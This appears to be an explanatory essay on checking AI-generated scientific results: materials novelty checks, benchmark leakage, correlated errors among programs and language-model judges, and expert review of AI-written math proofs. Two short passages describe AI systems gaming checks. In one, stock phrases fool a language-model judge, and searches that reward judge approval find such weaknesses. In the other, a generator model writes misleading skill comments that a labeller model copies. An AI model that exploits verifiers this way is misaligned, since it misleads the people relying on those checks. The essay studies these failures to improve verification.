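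### Selecting what the database misses

Most of A-Lab's problem compounds looked new but were close relatives of known compounds. A novelty check is a kind of evaluator, and a search that keeps only what passes the check will also keep candidates that the check wrongly labels as new.

Suppose a program predicts 1,000 stable compounds, of which 900 are already known in some form and 100 are new. Even a database check that identifies 95% of the known compounds misses 45, so 31% of the 145 compounds that appear new are already known. A laboratory then tries to make all 145. Known compounds are probably easier to make, so suppose it succeeds with 80% of them and 20% of the new ones. It makes 36 known compounds and 20 new ones, so nearly two-thirds of its apparent discoveries are already known.

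A similar case involves MatterGen, a Microsoft model that generates crystal structures. To demonstrate the model, the MatterGen team predicted a new compound, TaCr₂O₆, and reported making a disordered version. In *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, Juelsholt (2026) argues that the sample belongs to a family of tantalum–chromium oxides that chemists had described by 1971. The reference collection the team used to check for novelty contained a member of this family with equal amounts of the two metals, and MatterGen's training data contained three ordered versions of that compound.

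The two structures looked different partly because the researchers had drawn them a quarter-turn apart and listed a different oxygen atom. Once Juelsholt allowed for this, the oxygen positions differed by less than the measurement error. He also refitted the diffraction data and found that tantalum made up 43% of the metal atoms, closer to the known compound's 50% than to the predicted 33%. He warns that the 43% figure could be wrong, because the MatterGen team did not describe their instrument. Chemists disagree about whether a new proportion in a known mixture counts as a new material. The known compound is slightly stiffer than the sample (its bulk modulus is 181 gigapascals, against 169), which weakens the case that the new proportion was valuable for its hardness.

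### Why GNoME's ratio isn't a success rate

Google DeepMind's GNoME project predicted about 2.2 million new crystal structures. By the time DeepMind published the work in November 2023, other laboratories had independently made 736 of them. *From prediction to realization*, a paper on AI in inorganic chemistry, presents this gap between predicted and realised compounds as the field's central challenge.

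Chemists had made about 1 in 3,000 of the structures GNoME predicted, but this ratio doesn't measure GNoME's accuracy, because nobody had tried to make most of them. The 736 structures made would represent a success rate of 74% if chemists had attempted 1,000, but less than 1% if they had attempted 100,000. The published figures are compatible with both.

The 736 matches don't show that the remaining predictions are reliable either. DeepMind trained GNoME on a 2021 copy of the main database of experimental crystals, and Leeman and colleagues agree that predicting compounds chemists reported later is a success. But matches only test whether the list includes real compounds, not how many false ones it includes. A list of every conceivable crystal would include every crystal chemists later discover, but it wouldn't help them choose what to make. Leeman and colleagues also noticed problems with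 disorder in the small part of GNoME's list that they examined.

Published chemistry doesn't show how many syntheses were attempted, because journals rarely report the failed ones, which are informative. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which Paul Raccuglia and colleagues trained a model on unpublished failures from their laboratory. The model chose better conditions for making new vanadium selenites than experienced chemists did.

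### Remembering the answer

A system may also pass a known-case test because it already had access to the answer, a problem called leakage. If it has memorized the answers to 70% of the test problems and can solve 20% of the rest, it will score 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 76% on the test but only 20% on problems that are new to it. The upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate after n straight passes is also misleading unless n counts only problems whose answers the system couldn't have accessed.

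Testing on unsolved problems can prevent leakage only if someone knows which problems are unsolved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. According to The Decoder, other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website listing the problems, called it "a dramatic misinterpretation". On his site, "open" meant only that he personally knew of no solution, and GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed. The researchers admitted the mistake and deleted most of the posts.

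GPT-5's literature search was useful, because papers on these problems are scattered and use inconsistent terminology. But the claim depended on GPT-5 having produced the proofs, and it had only found them. Assuming a problem is unsolved because it is listed as open is much the same mistake as assuming a compound is new because a database doesn't list it. AI systems have since settled Erdős problems that were still open, including the unit distance conjecture, so the episode is little evidence of what they can do now. It does show that a list of open problems needs a literature search before anyone uses it as a test.

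One safeguard is to restrict a system to what people knew at a certain date. *GRACE* (Hill and Ryoo, 2026) describes an agent that reads about a particle-physics experiment, builds a simplified simulation of it and looks for improvements to the detector. Hill and Ryoo tested the agent on past experiments and report that its suggestions agreed with known upgrade priorities. This is evidence of design ability only if the agent had no prior information about the upgrades.

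Hill and Ryoo therefore set a knowledge cut-off at each paper's publication date. For DarkSide-50, a liquid-argon detector, the agent takes the design from the paper but not the published performance, which it has to work out by simulation. Its reference database contains textbook physics, such as how much light liquid argon emits, but no optimised designs.

A cut-off on what an agent may read doesn't erase what its language model learned in training, and a recent model's training data may cover later detectors. Telling the model to ignore that knowledge is a weaker safeguard than using one whose training data end before the cut-off. GNoME's 2021 copy of the crystal database is closer to the stronger kind. Even then, old results can be missing from the database. The disordered form of MgCuP₂O₇, another A-Lab target, was published in 1990 but wasn't in the main database of experimental crystals.

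### Stronger tests

A better test would hold out whole families of related cases instead of individual ones. Suppose a researcher independently assigns each of A-Lab's five lead–antimony oxides to the training data with 80% probability. If one of them is in the test set, the chance that at least one of its four relatives is in the training data is 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.8%. A model could then succeed by copying a relative's structure. Holding out all five, along with the known disordered versions, would show whether the model can handle an unfamiliar family. Similarly, in mathematics, AlphaEvolve's program for the grid-covering problem was reliable only for perfect squares, and holding out all other sizes would have revealed this weakness.

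Researchers could also register their predictions before taking measurements. For a crystal, they would record the exact structure, the known compounds that might form from the same ingredients, and the peaks that would tell them apart. This would have helped with several of A-Lab's compounds. In eight cases, the team fitted the data with a different structure from the one they had predicted, often because they suspected disorder. That can be a reasonable way to identify a sample, but it no longer tests the original prediction. Registering the 9.3° peak for MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄ would also have made clear that the scan had to start below 10°.

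Bisht and colleagues go further and propose a central repository to register all AI-generated hypotheses. If it also recorded the outcome of every attempt, including failures, it would provide the total number of attempts, which GNoME's figures lack.

Researchers could group their results by how similar each candidate is to known cases. Szymanski and colleagues found that recipes based on published syntheses were more likely to work when the target closely resembled the materials in those syntheses. These recipes produced 30 of the 36 confirmed compounds, so the overall success rate would probably be lower for less familiar targets.

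Suppose a tool passes 76 of 80 tests (95%) close to its training data and 8 of 20 tests (40%) far from it, for an overall score of 84%. If 90% of the candidates in a new search are far from the training data, the expected score is 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 40%, or about 46%. This estimate is rough because 8 passes out of 20 are compatible with a true rate from about 19% to 64%. Another 80 distant tests would improve the estimate much more than another 80 close ones.

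The measure of distance between new and known cases also needs care. Mathematicians might use the size of a graph or a prime, while chemists might compare compositions and structures. A measure that changes when someone rotates a crystal, or replaces a random mixture with an ordered one, would rank some of the most familiar materials among the most distant.

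## Do separate checks fail independently?

A researcher who can't rely on known cases may check a new candidate twice, using two programs, two reviewers or two language models. If each check misses one faulty candidate in ten, one in a hundred will get past both only if the checks fail independently, meaning that the second is no more likely to miss a fault when the first has missed it.

### The joint miss rate

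Suppose each check misses a faulty candidate with probability p. Let X be 1 if the first check misses the fault and 0 if it catches it, and define Y in the same way for the second check. X and Y both have mean p and variance p(1 − p). Their product is 1 only when both checks miss, so the mean of XY is the joint miss rate. The covariance of X and Y is this rate minus p², and dividing by the variance gives their correlation:

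ρ = (joint miss rate − p²) / (p(1 − p))

Rearranging gives

joint miss rate = p² + ρp(1 − p).

If each of two checks misses 10% of faults (p = 0.1) and their misses are independent (ρ = 0), both miss 1% of faults. If the misses have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5%, so the second check misses 55% of the faults that the first one missed. If ρ = 1, the joint rate is 10%, and the second check adds nothing.

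Correlation matters more when the checks rarely miss faults. If each misses one fault in 1,000, two independent checks both miss one in a million. A correlation of 0.1 between their misses raises this about 100-fold, to one in 10,000.

Two checks can be correlated even if nobody copied anything, because some faults are harder to spot than others. Suppose a tenth of faults are subtle, and each check misses 55% of those but only 5% of the rest. Each check then misses 0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 10% of faults overall. Even if the checks are independent on any given fault, both miss 0.1 × 0.55² + 0.9 × 0.05² = 3.25% of faults, which corresponds to a correlation of ρ = 0.25. Eckhardt and Lee made a similar argument about software in 1985.

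### Knight and Leveson's experiment

In N-version programming, several people or teams each write a program from the same specification. A computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently.

Knight and Leveson had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to read simulated radar points, test 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

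Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of these. If the programs had failed independently, we would expect about 127 joint failures, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

Students at the two universities made some of the same mistakes. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but not after rounding. For example, an angle of 0.002 radians is twice an angle of 0.001 radians, but their cosines differ by less than 0.000002. Some students also tested whether three points lie on a line by measuring the angle at one of them, but forgot that this angle can be either 0° or 180°. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times,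 and the first program failed every time the second did.

Knight and Leveson attribute these mistakes to gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis, not to the specification, which they had revised after problems in an earlier experiment.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students argued that the experiment's student programmers had worked too casually, and that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA experiments hadn't tested for independence. The critics had counted identical faults, but programs can also fail on the same input because of different mistakes in different places. A NASA-led team that included one of the critics later tested 20 programs written under a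 stricter process and also found that they did not fail independently.

Voting still helped. In the original experiment, the average failure rate was 0.0007 for a single program and 0.00004 for a group of three, roughly 17 times lower. If the programs had failed independently, the rate for three would have been about 0.000001, more than 600 times lower than for a single program. Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it didn't work.

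### The same experiment with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently.

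Using different programming languages did not prevent programs from failing on the same inputs. Of the 146 pairs in which the two programs were in different languages and each failed at least once, 81 had programs that failed on exactly the same inputs.

The most common mistake was in testing whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than necessary. For the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 1), that circle has a radius of 2.5, but a circle of radius 2 centred at (2, 0) contains all three. If the given radius is 2.2, the points fit, but a program with this mistake rejects them.

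Ron and colleagues also tried every group of three programs. Voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Voting works well against a mistake that only one program makes, but if two of the three make the same mistake, they outvote the correct one.

A larger study suggests that changing the model matters more than changing the programming language. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested programs from 12 language models on 224 problems. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, but less than 30% when all the programs came from the same model.

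### Language models as judges

Some researchers use a panel of language models to judge candidates or proofs that a program can't check exactly. If n judges make errors with an average correlation of ρ, their average error rate varies as much as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Statisticians call this the effective sample size. However many judges join the panel, it can't exceed 1/ρ.

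Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured these correlations on a test in which judges choose the better of two answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used a test of whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

| Panel | Average correlation | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|
| Ten judges built from five open-weight models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
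| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |

The three strongest models were each right 91–93% of the time, but they made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. With an error rate of p = 0.08 and a correlation of ρ = 0.56, the joint miss formula gives a similar result: a joint error rate of about 4.8%, or 7.4 times the independent rate of 0.64%. Judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from the same company.

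Hossain and colleagues checked whether stronger models share more errors because the questions they still get wrong are the hardest. Adjusting for difficulty, as measured by the weaker models, barely changed the correlation on this test. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, also found that more accurate models have more correlated errors. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random.

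Mixing strong and weak judges reduces the correlation but doesn't necessarily improve the verdict. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to six strong ones, the effective number of judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8 and the accuracy of their majority vote rose from 90% to 91.5%, but the three strongest models alone reached 93.3%.

Even a unanimous panel can be wrong fairly often. In Kohli's main test, all nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those. If judges with the same average accuracy had erred independently, their unanimous answers would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, and those people often disagreed, so some of the apparent errors may be reasonable readings.

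A search can make shared errors among judges more common by finding answers that fool them. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automated verification, reports that answers made up of only a single symbol or a stock opening phrase fooled the older model Llama-3-70B about 81% of the time. If several judges share such a weakness, a search that rewards their approval will tend to find it. The correlation between the judges' errors on ordinary answers would then understate the correlation on the answers the search selects.

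### Grading proofs

These correlations come from judging short answers, so they may not apply to proofs. But rerunning a weak proof grader seems to help little. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested graders three times each on 21 proofs, 10 of them invalid. The standard language-model graders consistently missed the flaws planted in the invalid proofs. An agent that checked each step strictly caught all 10 but also rejected 3 of the 11 valid proofs.

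A different kind of evidence can help more than another opinion. In *FaithSieve*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 to find the first error in each proof, or confirm that there was none, for a set of 350 olympiad-level problems. It was right 72.3% of the time. Breaking the proofs into smaller steps, translating suspicious steps into Lean and using Lean's results as evidence raised accuracy to 81.4%.

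Lean's kernel rejects invalid arguments, even fluent ones, but a language model judges whether each Lean statement matches the original step. If that model misreads the step in the same way as the model that translated it, Lean may confirm the wrong claim. The AI audits of theorem statements from the *Annals of Mathematics* have a similar weakness, since two of the three used the same model.

### Copying the producer's explanation

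Two checks can also fail together because one relies on the other's output. Dharna and colleagues describe a simple example, ACES, a system for generating varied programming puzzles. One language model wrote the puzzles, and another labelled the skills needed to solve them, such as string manipulation. The system used these labels to fill an archive with puzzles that required different combinations of skills.

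In one test, the researchers started the archive with only three puzzles. The first model began adding code comments that listed skills the puzzle supposedly needed, even when the code was simple and unrelated to those skills. The second model copied the skills from the comments, so the archive appeared to fill with varied puzzles. The researchers fixed this by showing the second model only the code.

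Using a different model as the labeller would not have been enough if that model had also trusted the comments. A mathematician who reads a proof's introduction before checking its lemmas runs a similar risk. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes AI tools for economic theory, recommends that verification come from "a source the prover cannot satisfy by agreement", such as a proof assistant's kernel.

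Hiding a good explanation can make a correct proof much harder to check. One compromise is to have the checker record a verdict based on the candidate alone, then read the explanation and record any change to that verdict.

### A fast checker and a slow one

Correlation matters less when one of the checks is very reliable. Two checks can't jointly miss more faults than the better one misses alone, so a search can use a fast, unreliable checker if a slow, trusted one makes the final decision.

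Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan (2025), in *AI as a research partner*, used this arrangement for problems in complexity theory. One problem, MAX-4-CUT, is to divide a graph's nodes into four sets so that as many edges as possible run between different sets. Finding the best division is NP-hard, so researchers don't expect any efficient method to solve every case. Earlier researchers had proved that even guaranteeing 98.83% of the maximum is NP-hard. Nagda and colleagues lowered this threshold to 98.7%.

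The proof uses a gadget, a small graph that translates part of a problem known to be hard into part of MAX-4-CUT. AlphaEvolve found one with 19 nodes, in which some edges weigh up to 1,429 times as much as others. There are 4¹⁹, or about 275 billion, ways to divide 19 nodes into four labelled sets. A program checking a million a second would need about three days to try them all.

AlphaEvolve's checker was 10,000 times as fast as the original brute-force program, partly because it ruled out many possibilities at once. That would cut the three days to about half a minute, so the search could try much larger gadgets. The original program then checked the final ones.

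This final check covered only the gadgets that the search selected. If the fast checker had wrongly rejected a better gadget, the final check would not have caught the error. The final check also didn't cover the general argument that turns a gadget into a theorem about MAX-4-CUT, which rests on an established proof framework. If the researchers had given both programs the wrong conditions for a valid gadget, both would have accepted the same invalid ones.

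### What has to differ

Two checks are more independent if they share less, but most pairs share something:

| What both checks use | Example of a fault that both could miss | A more independent check |
|---|---|---|
| The same code | A bug in the routine that calculates eigenvalues | A new program that uses a different library |
| The same data | An error in the computed crystal structures that A-Lab used to choose and identify its compounds | Measurements that don't depend on those structures |
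| The same numerical method | An overlap between circles that is smaller than the tolerance | Exact or interval arithmetic |
| The same assumptions | Thermal noise that both simulators leave out | A model with more physics, or an experiment |
| The same people | A misunderstanding of the geometry | A specialist with different training |
| The producer's explanation | A false comment in the code | A checker that sees only the candidate |

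Wagner's program found a 19-vertex counterexample to the conjecture about λ₁ + μ. Rerunning it with the same random numbers should produce the same graph and score, including the effect of any bug. Rerunning it with different random numbers shows whether the search depended on luck, but it still uses the same scoring function, so any bug in that function would remain.

A reimplementation, such as the one by Damnjanović and colleagues, can catch mistakes in that function. If their search software and their separate checking script disagreed about an eigenvalue, at least one would have to be wrong. Checking Wagner's graph by hand is even more independent, because the exact calculation doesn't use an eigenvalue routine.

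However, all these checks rely on the same statement of the conjecture. If two programmers work from a summary that omits the word "connected", both programs will accept the graph with no edges as a counterexample. To catch that mistake, somebody has to check the summary against the original paper.

### Measuring the correlation

A researcher can estimate the correlation between two checks by testing both on the same known faults. Suppose she plants 200 faults and each check misses 20, including 11 that both miss. The joint miss rate is 11/200, or 5.5%, so the correlation ρ is (0.055 − 0.01)/0.09 = 0.5. If she had recorded only that each check catches 90% of faults and assumed they fail independently, she would have expected both to miss about two of the same faults.

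The planted faults need to resemble real ones. Knight and Leveson suggest that people who design tests may overlook the same cases as people who write programs. Faults from past candidates that wrongly passed a check may therefore be more useful than faults the researcher invents, especially if those candidates came from the kind of search she plans to run.

Planting faults also can't establish extremely low joint miss rates. If two checks jointly miss none of n planted faults, the 95% upper confidence bound on their joint miss rate is about 3/n, so showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million faults. Butler and Finelli make a similar argument about software that must almost never fail in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They conclude that experiments can't justify assuming independence at that level, and that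 subjective arguments aren't strong enough to replace experiments.

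## Can expert review keep up, and how reliable is it?

Experts miss faults too, and their miss rate is hard to measure because nobody can test a mathematician on a million random inputs. AI systems also now write proofs much faster than experts can read them.

On 6 October 2026, four weeks after announcing its Navier–Stokes proof, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged sufficiently significant, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The manuscripts belong to 372 families. A family can include a main result, companion arguments, consequences and alternative proofs, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

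Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results are formalised in Lean. If each family has one main result, about 216 main results are not formalised. OpenAI warned that some of these could contain errors.

### Errors found within a day

On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others to repair proofs, correct statements, clarify hypotheses and update one citation.

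Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti reports that OpenAI says it discovered the problems in an internal audit, while Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts. Either OpenAI published before finishing its own checks and its audit then found the error, or those checks missed the error and outsiders found it.

The 17 affected manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but the error rate could be much higher, because few people can have read many of the manuscripts closely in a day. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that he suspects there are more errors. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. These totals date from October 2026, and OpenAI has said it will keep adding corrections and formalisations.

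### The cost of finding what matters

Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts related to his speciality, number theory. Infobae (2026) reports that he found only seven relevant, and that only one was formally verified in Lean. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the roughly 40-page list of abstracts overwhelming.

If a careful review takes 40 hours, reviewing all 722 manuscripts once would take one person 28,880 hours, or more than 14 years of full-time work. If reviewers instead spent an hour sorting each manuscript and reviewed only the 23% that Buzzard's sample suggests, they would need about 7,400 hours. This estimate is rough because Buzzard looked at only one subject, and a manuscript he found irrelevant might matter to somebody else.

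A thousand mathematicians could split the full 28,880 hours and spend less than 30 hours each, but the work doesn't divide evenly. Only a few people may know a subject well enough to review a particular proof, and they may all be busy.

Poor writing adds to reviewers' work. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, however, found that the papers he looked at were better at citing other people's work.

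Asking another language model is not a reliable substitute for expert review. 24 Kanal's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026) reports that Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the most prominent of OpenAI's results. The response called the result a serious hallucination and advised against citing it without a full expert audit. A model might produce such a response because it found a gap, or because the claim was more ambitious than anything in its training data. Unless the response identifies a faulty step that a person can check, it is little evidence for or against the result.

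### Grading answers to 700 Erdős problems

An earlier study provides the kind of breakdown that the October release lacks. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026), Tony Feng and colleagues ran a Google DeepMind agent called Aletheia on 700 problems that Thomas Bloom's website listed as open. An AI verifier reduced the output to 212 answers that might be correct, and mathematicians then graded them. They gave a definite grade to 200:

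| Grade | Answers |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally wrong | 137 |
| Correct only on a reading that missed the point of the problem, often a trivial one | 50 |
| Correct, but already in the literature | 8 |
| Correct and apparently new | 5 |

More than two-thirds of the graded answers were wrong, even though the verifier had already selected them. Experts had to consider about 42 answers for each one that seemed new. A stronger model would probably do better, so these rates shouldn't be applied to OpenAI's manuscripts. But they show how much reviewing it can take to find a handful of results.

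A small change in wording can make a hard problem trivial. The Erdős–Straus conjecture, for example, says that for every whole number n ≥ 2, 4/n equals 1/a + 1/b + 1/c for some positive whole numbers a, b and c. If someone copied it without the word "positive", the problem would be easy. When n = 4k + 1, 4/n equals 1/k − 1/(kn), and splitting the last fraction into two equal parts gives the three fractions. For n = 5, 4/5 = 1 − 1/10 − 1/10. Similar identities cover the other values of n. The algebra in this proof is correct, so a reviewer would need to know the original problem to reject it as an answer to Erdős and Straus.

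Feng and colleagues concluded that the problems they resolved had remained open because they were obscure rather than difficult. They also warned that a model may reproduce an argument from its training data without citing it, and that reviewers may struggle to detect this. According to Scientific American, originality is even harder to judge than correctness. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto told the magazine that "nothing in math is totally without precedent".

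### First Proof and a reversed judgement

In February 2026 a group of mathematicians ran a test called First Proof. They posed ten problems from their own research and encrypted the answers, so that AI systems had to produce proofs before anyone outside the group could see the solutions. Soon after the group released the answers, experts were questioning several submissions that had looked credible.

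OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten First Proof problems, consulted experts about the results, and at first thought six of the proofs were likely to be correct. Commentary from the First Proof group and others then convinced the company that its answer to Problem 2 was wrong, and OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) lowers the count to at least five. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* also counts five, compared with two for publicly available models.

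The test wasn't fully autonomous, because OpenAI staff had experts review outputs and asked the model to expand some of its answers. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the methodology "leaves a lot to be desired".

Google DeepMind also entered Aletheia, which solved six of the ten problems according to majority votes of the experts who assessed its answers. The experts disagreed about Problem 8, and a majority vote doesn't settle whether that proof is correct.

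One reversal among six favourable judgements is too little evidence to estimate how often experts wrongly accept a proof. If the judgements were independent, the result would be compatible with a long-run rate from under 1% to about 64%. The reversal does show that initial expert approval can be wrong, and that publishing the proof helped outsiders correct the error.

### What a reviewer can certify

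The ten results that OpenAI announced on 1 August 2026 have a more detailed review record. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) gives the length of the document presenting them as 249 pages. Sienicki and Sienicki examined 18 assessments of the document's ten chapters. In the main results, they found no confirmed substantive error that had survived further checking, but they don't claim that reviewers verified all ten proofs.

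They sort a reviewer's findings about a step into four categories:

| Finding | Meaning | Example from the ten results |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed error | A false statement, invalid inference, broken hypothesis or working counterexample | None surviving in a main result |
| Unresolved gap | A necessary step without enough justification | Possibly some steps in Chapter 8 |
| Expository omission | A missing derivation that a reader can supply without changing the claim | An optimisation in Chapter 10 that the text calls "direct" |
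| Verification incomplete | Too little checking to judge the step either way | Analytic arguments in Chapter 8 |

A reviewer who finds no error may have checked the whole proof or only parts of it. One reviewer of Chapter 1, for example, independently recalculated its central constant, ½ log₂(2π/e), or about 0.6044, and got the same value. This makes some mistakes in the final formula unlikely, but the reviewer didn't claim to have rederived every estimate.

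Reviewers can also disagree about whether a proof is ready even when none of them has found an error. Chapter 8 concerns Ehrhart's volume conjecture, which limits the volume of a convex body whose centre of mass is the only point inside it with whole-number coordinates. One reviewer asked for minor revisions, but another asked for major ones because the paper compressed several analytic steps too much to check independently.

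In a later paper, J. Liu claims to determine which bodies reach the limit. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that this is a different question from whether the limit holds, so Liu's paper doesn't fill the gaps in Chapter 8.

Other follow-up work is more helpful. Chapter 7 shows that it is hard to find a point in an n-dimensional lattice, a regular grid of points, that is even approximately the closest to a given target. OpenAI's result covers approximations within a factor of n^(1/400) of the shortest distance, and a preprint by Z. Song raises this to nearly n^(1/8). For n = 1,000,000, these factors are about 1.04 and 5.6. If guaranteeing an answer within 5.6 times the shortest distance is hard, guaranteeing one within 1.04 times must be hard too. Song's theorem therefore implies OpenAI's, provided that it is correct and uses the same definitions and assumptions, so it supports the result without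 anyone having to check OpenAI's proof.

The audit is limited partly because several of the 18 assessments cover the same chapter, three chapters have only one each, and the number of documents can't be taken as the number of independent reviewers. Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki also organised the project and wrote some of the reviews, so they aren't independent of the record they assess. They disclose this, along with their use of AI in writing the article.

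Their method makes the record more useful by asking each reviewer to state what they checked, any conflicts of interest, how they used AI and what remains uncertain. They also want future reports to identify the exact version of the manuscript, because otherwise a reader can't know whether a favourable review applies to a proof that OpenAI has since revised. Reviews need correcting too, as did the Chapter 6 objection, which arose from a missing bar over a symbol.

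### The advisory group's recommendations

AGMAI, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, has nine members and operates under the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. OpenAI first approached some of the members about an external advisory board, and they agreed with the company to set up an independent group instead. Hairer (2026) says in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that the members are unpaid and have signed nothing that restricts their public statements beyond ordinary confidentiality. The group has no power over companies' decisions.

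AGMAI received more than 600 replies when it asked mathematicians how AI companies should release results. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), it begins by asking companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. If companies continue, its recommendations depend on whether anyone understands the result.

If a mathematician fully understands a paper and takes responsibility for it, AGMAI recommends the usual route of a preprint, peer review and talks. If nobody does, AGMAI recommends that the company search the literature for related ideas, credit them, and have a model rewrite the proof in the style of an ordinary paper. The company should also fund efforts to understand the result, with existing non-profit institutions deciding who gets the money.

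OpenAI consulted the group before the October release and followed some of its advice:

| AGMAI's recommendation | What OpenAI did in October |
|---|---|
| Name the model and publish the prompts | Did neither |
| Publish a summary of the reasoning for each result | Published summaries for 10 of the 372 families |
| Give the time taken and estimated cost of each result | Gave an average, equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro |
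| Formalise proofs as far as possible, and state the status of the rest | Formalised about 42% of the main results |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository while exploring alternatives |
| Explain how it chose the problems and how many of comparable difficulty the model failed to solve | Gave the approximate number of problems posed, but no list of failures |

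Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that AGMAI said its participation did not validate OpenAI's results and that mathematicians still needed to examine them. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says the group confirmed the breakthroughs, which is wrong according to AGMAI's own account.

### Whether to publish before checking

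OpenAI argues for early disclosure on the grounds that mathematicians need time to adapt. Its September 2026 statement, *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, says the model's rapid progress surprised the company's own mathematicians and led them to discuss how to prepare the field. When it released the manuscripts, OpenAI also said it wanted to enable further progress. AGMAI agrees that companies should release significant results as soon as possible, but it wants them to release much more alongside the results.

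The August results support this argument. Within weeks, other mathematicians had strengthened the lattice theorem and used the method from Chapter 3 to construct new examples. They couldn't have done so if OpenAI had kept the proofs private until reviewers had checked every line. But that release contained only ten results, all with Lean formalisations.

Townsend thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first, because many mathematicians are sceptical. This would have made the first batch less than half the size and probably kept out the three withdrawn manuscripts, since Lean's kernel would have rejected the faulty step if somebody had formalised the same argument. But during the delay, other mathematicians might have spent months on problems that the model had already solved.

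Sutherland's objections concern transparency as well as correctness. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Sutherland says people should treat such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results. This objection is about the model's abilities rather than the truth of the theorems.

The Association for Human Mathematics objected more strongly, calling the release a demonstration of power rather than scholarship and asking mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Michael Douglas of Harvard said the release began a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics.

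### Why failed attempts matter

Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. Those failures matter when estimating how likely a solution is to be correct if it has not been formalised.

Suppose a model solves 300 of the problems it tries and writes a wrong proof for each of the rest, and the company's checks miss 2% of the wrong proofs. If the model tried 400 problems, it wrote 100 wrong proofs and two were published, so fewer than 1% of the 302 published proofs are wrong. If it tried 4,000 problems, 74 wrong proofs were published, or about 20% of the 374 published. The share of wrong proofs is higher in the second case only because the model tried more problems. For results with a faithful Lean statement and a complete proof, the number of attempts matters much less for correctness, because almost no wrong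 proofs should get through.

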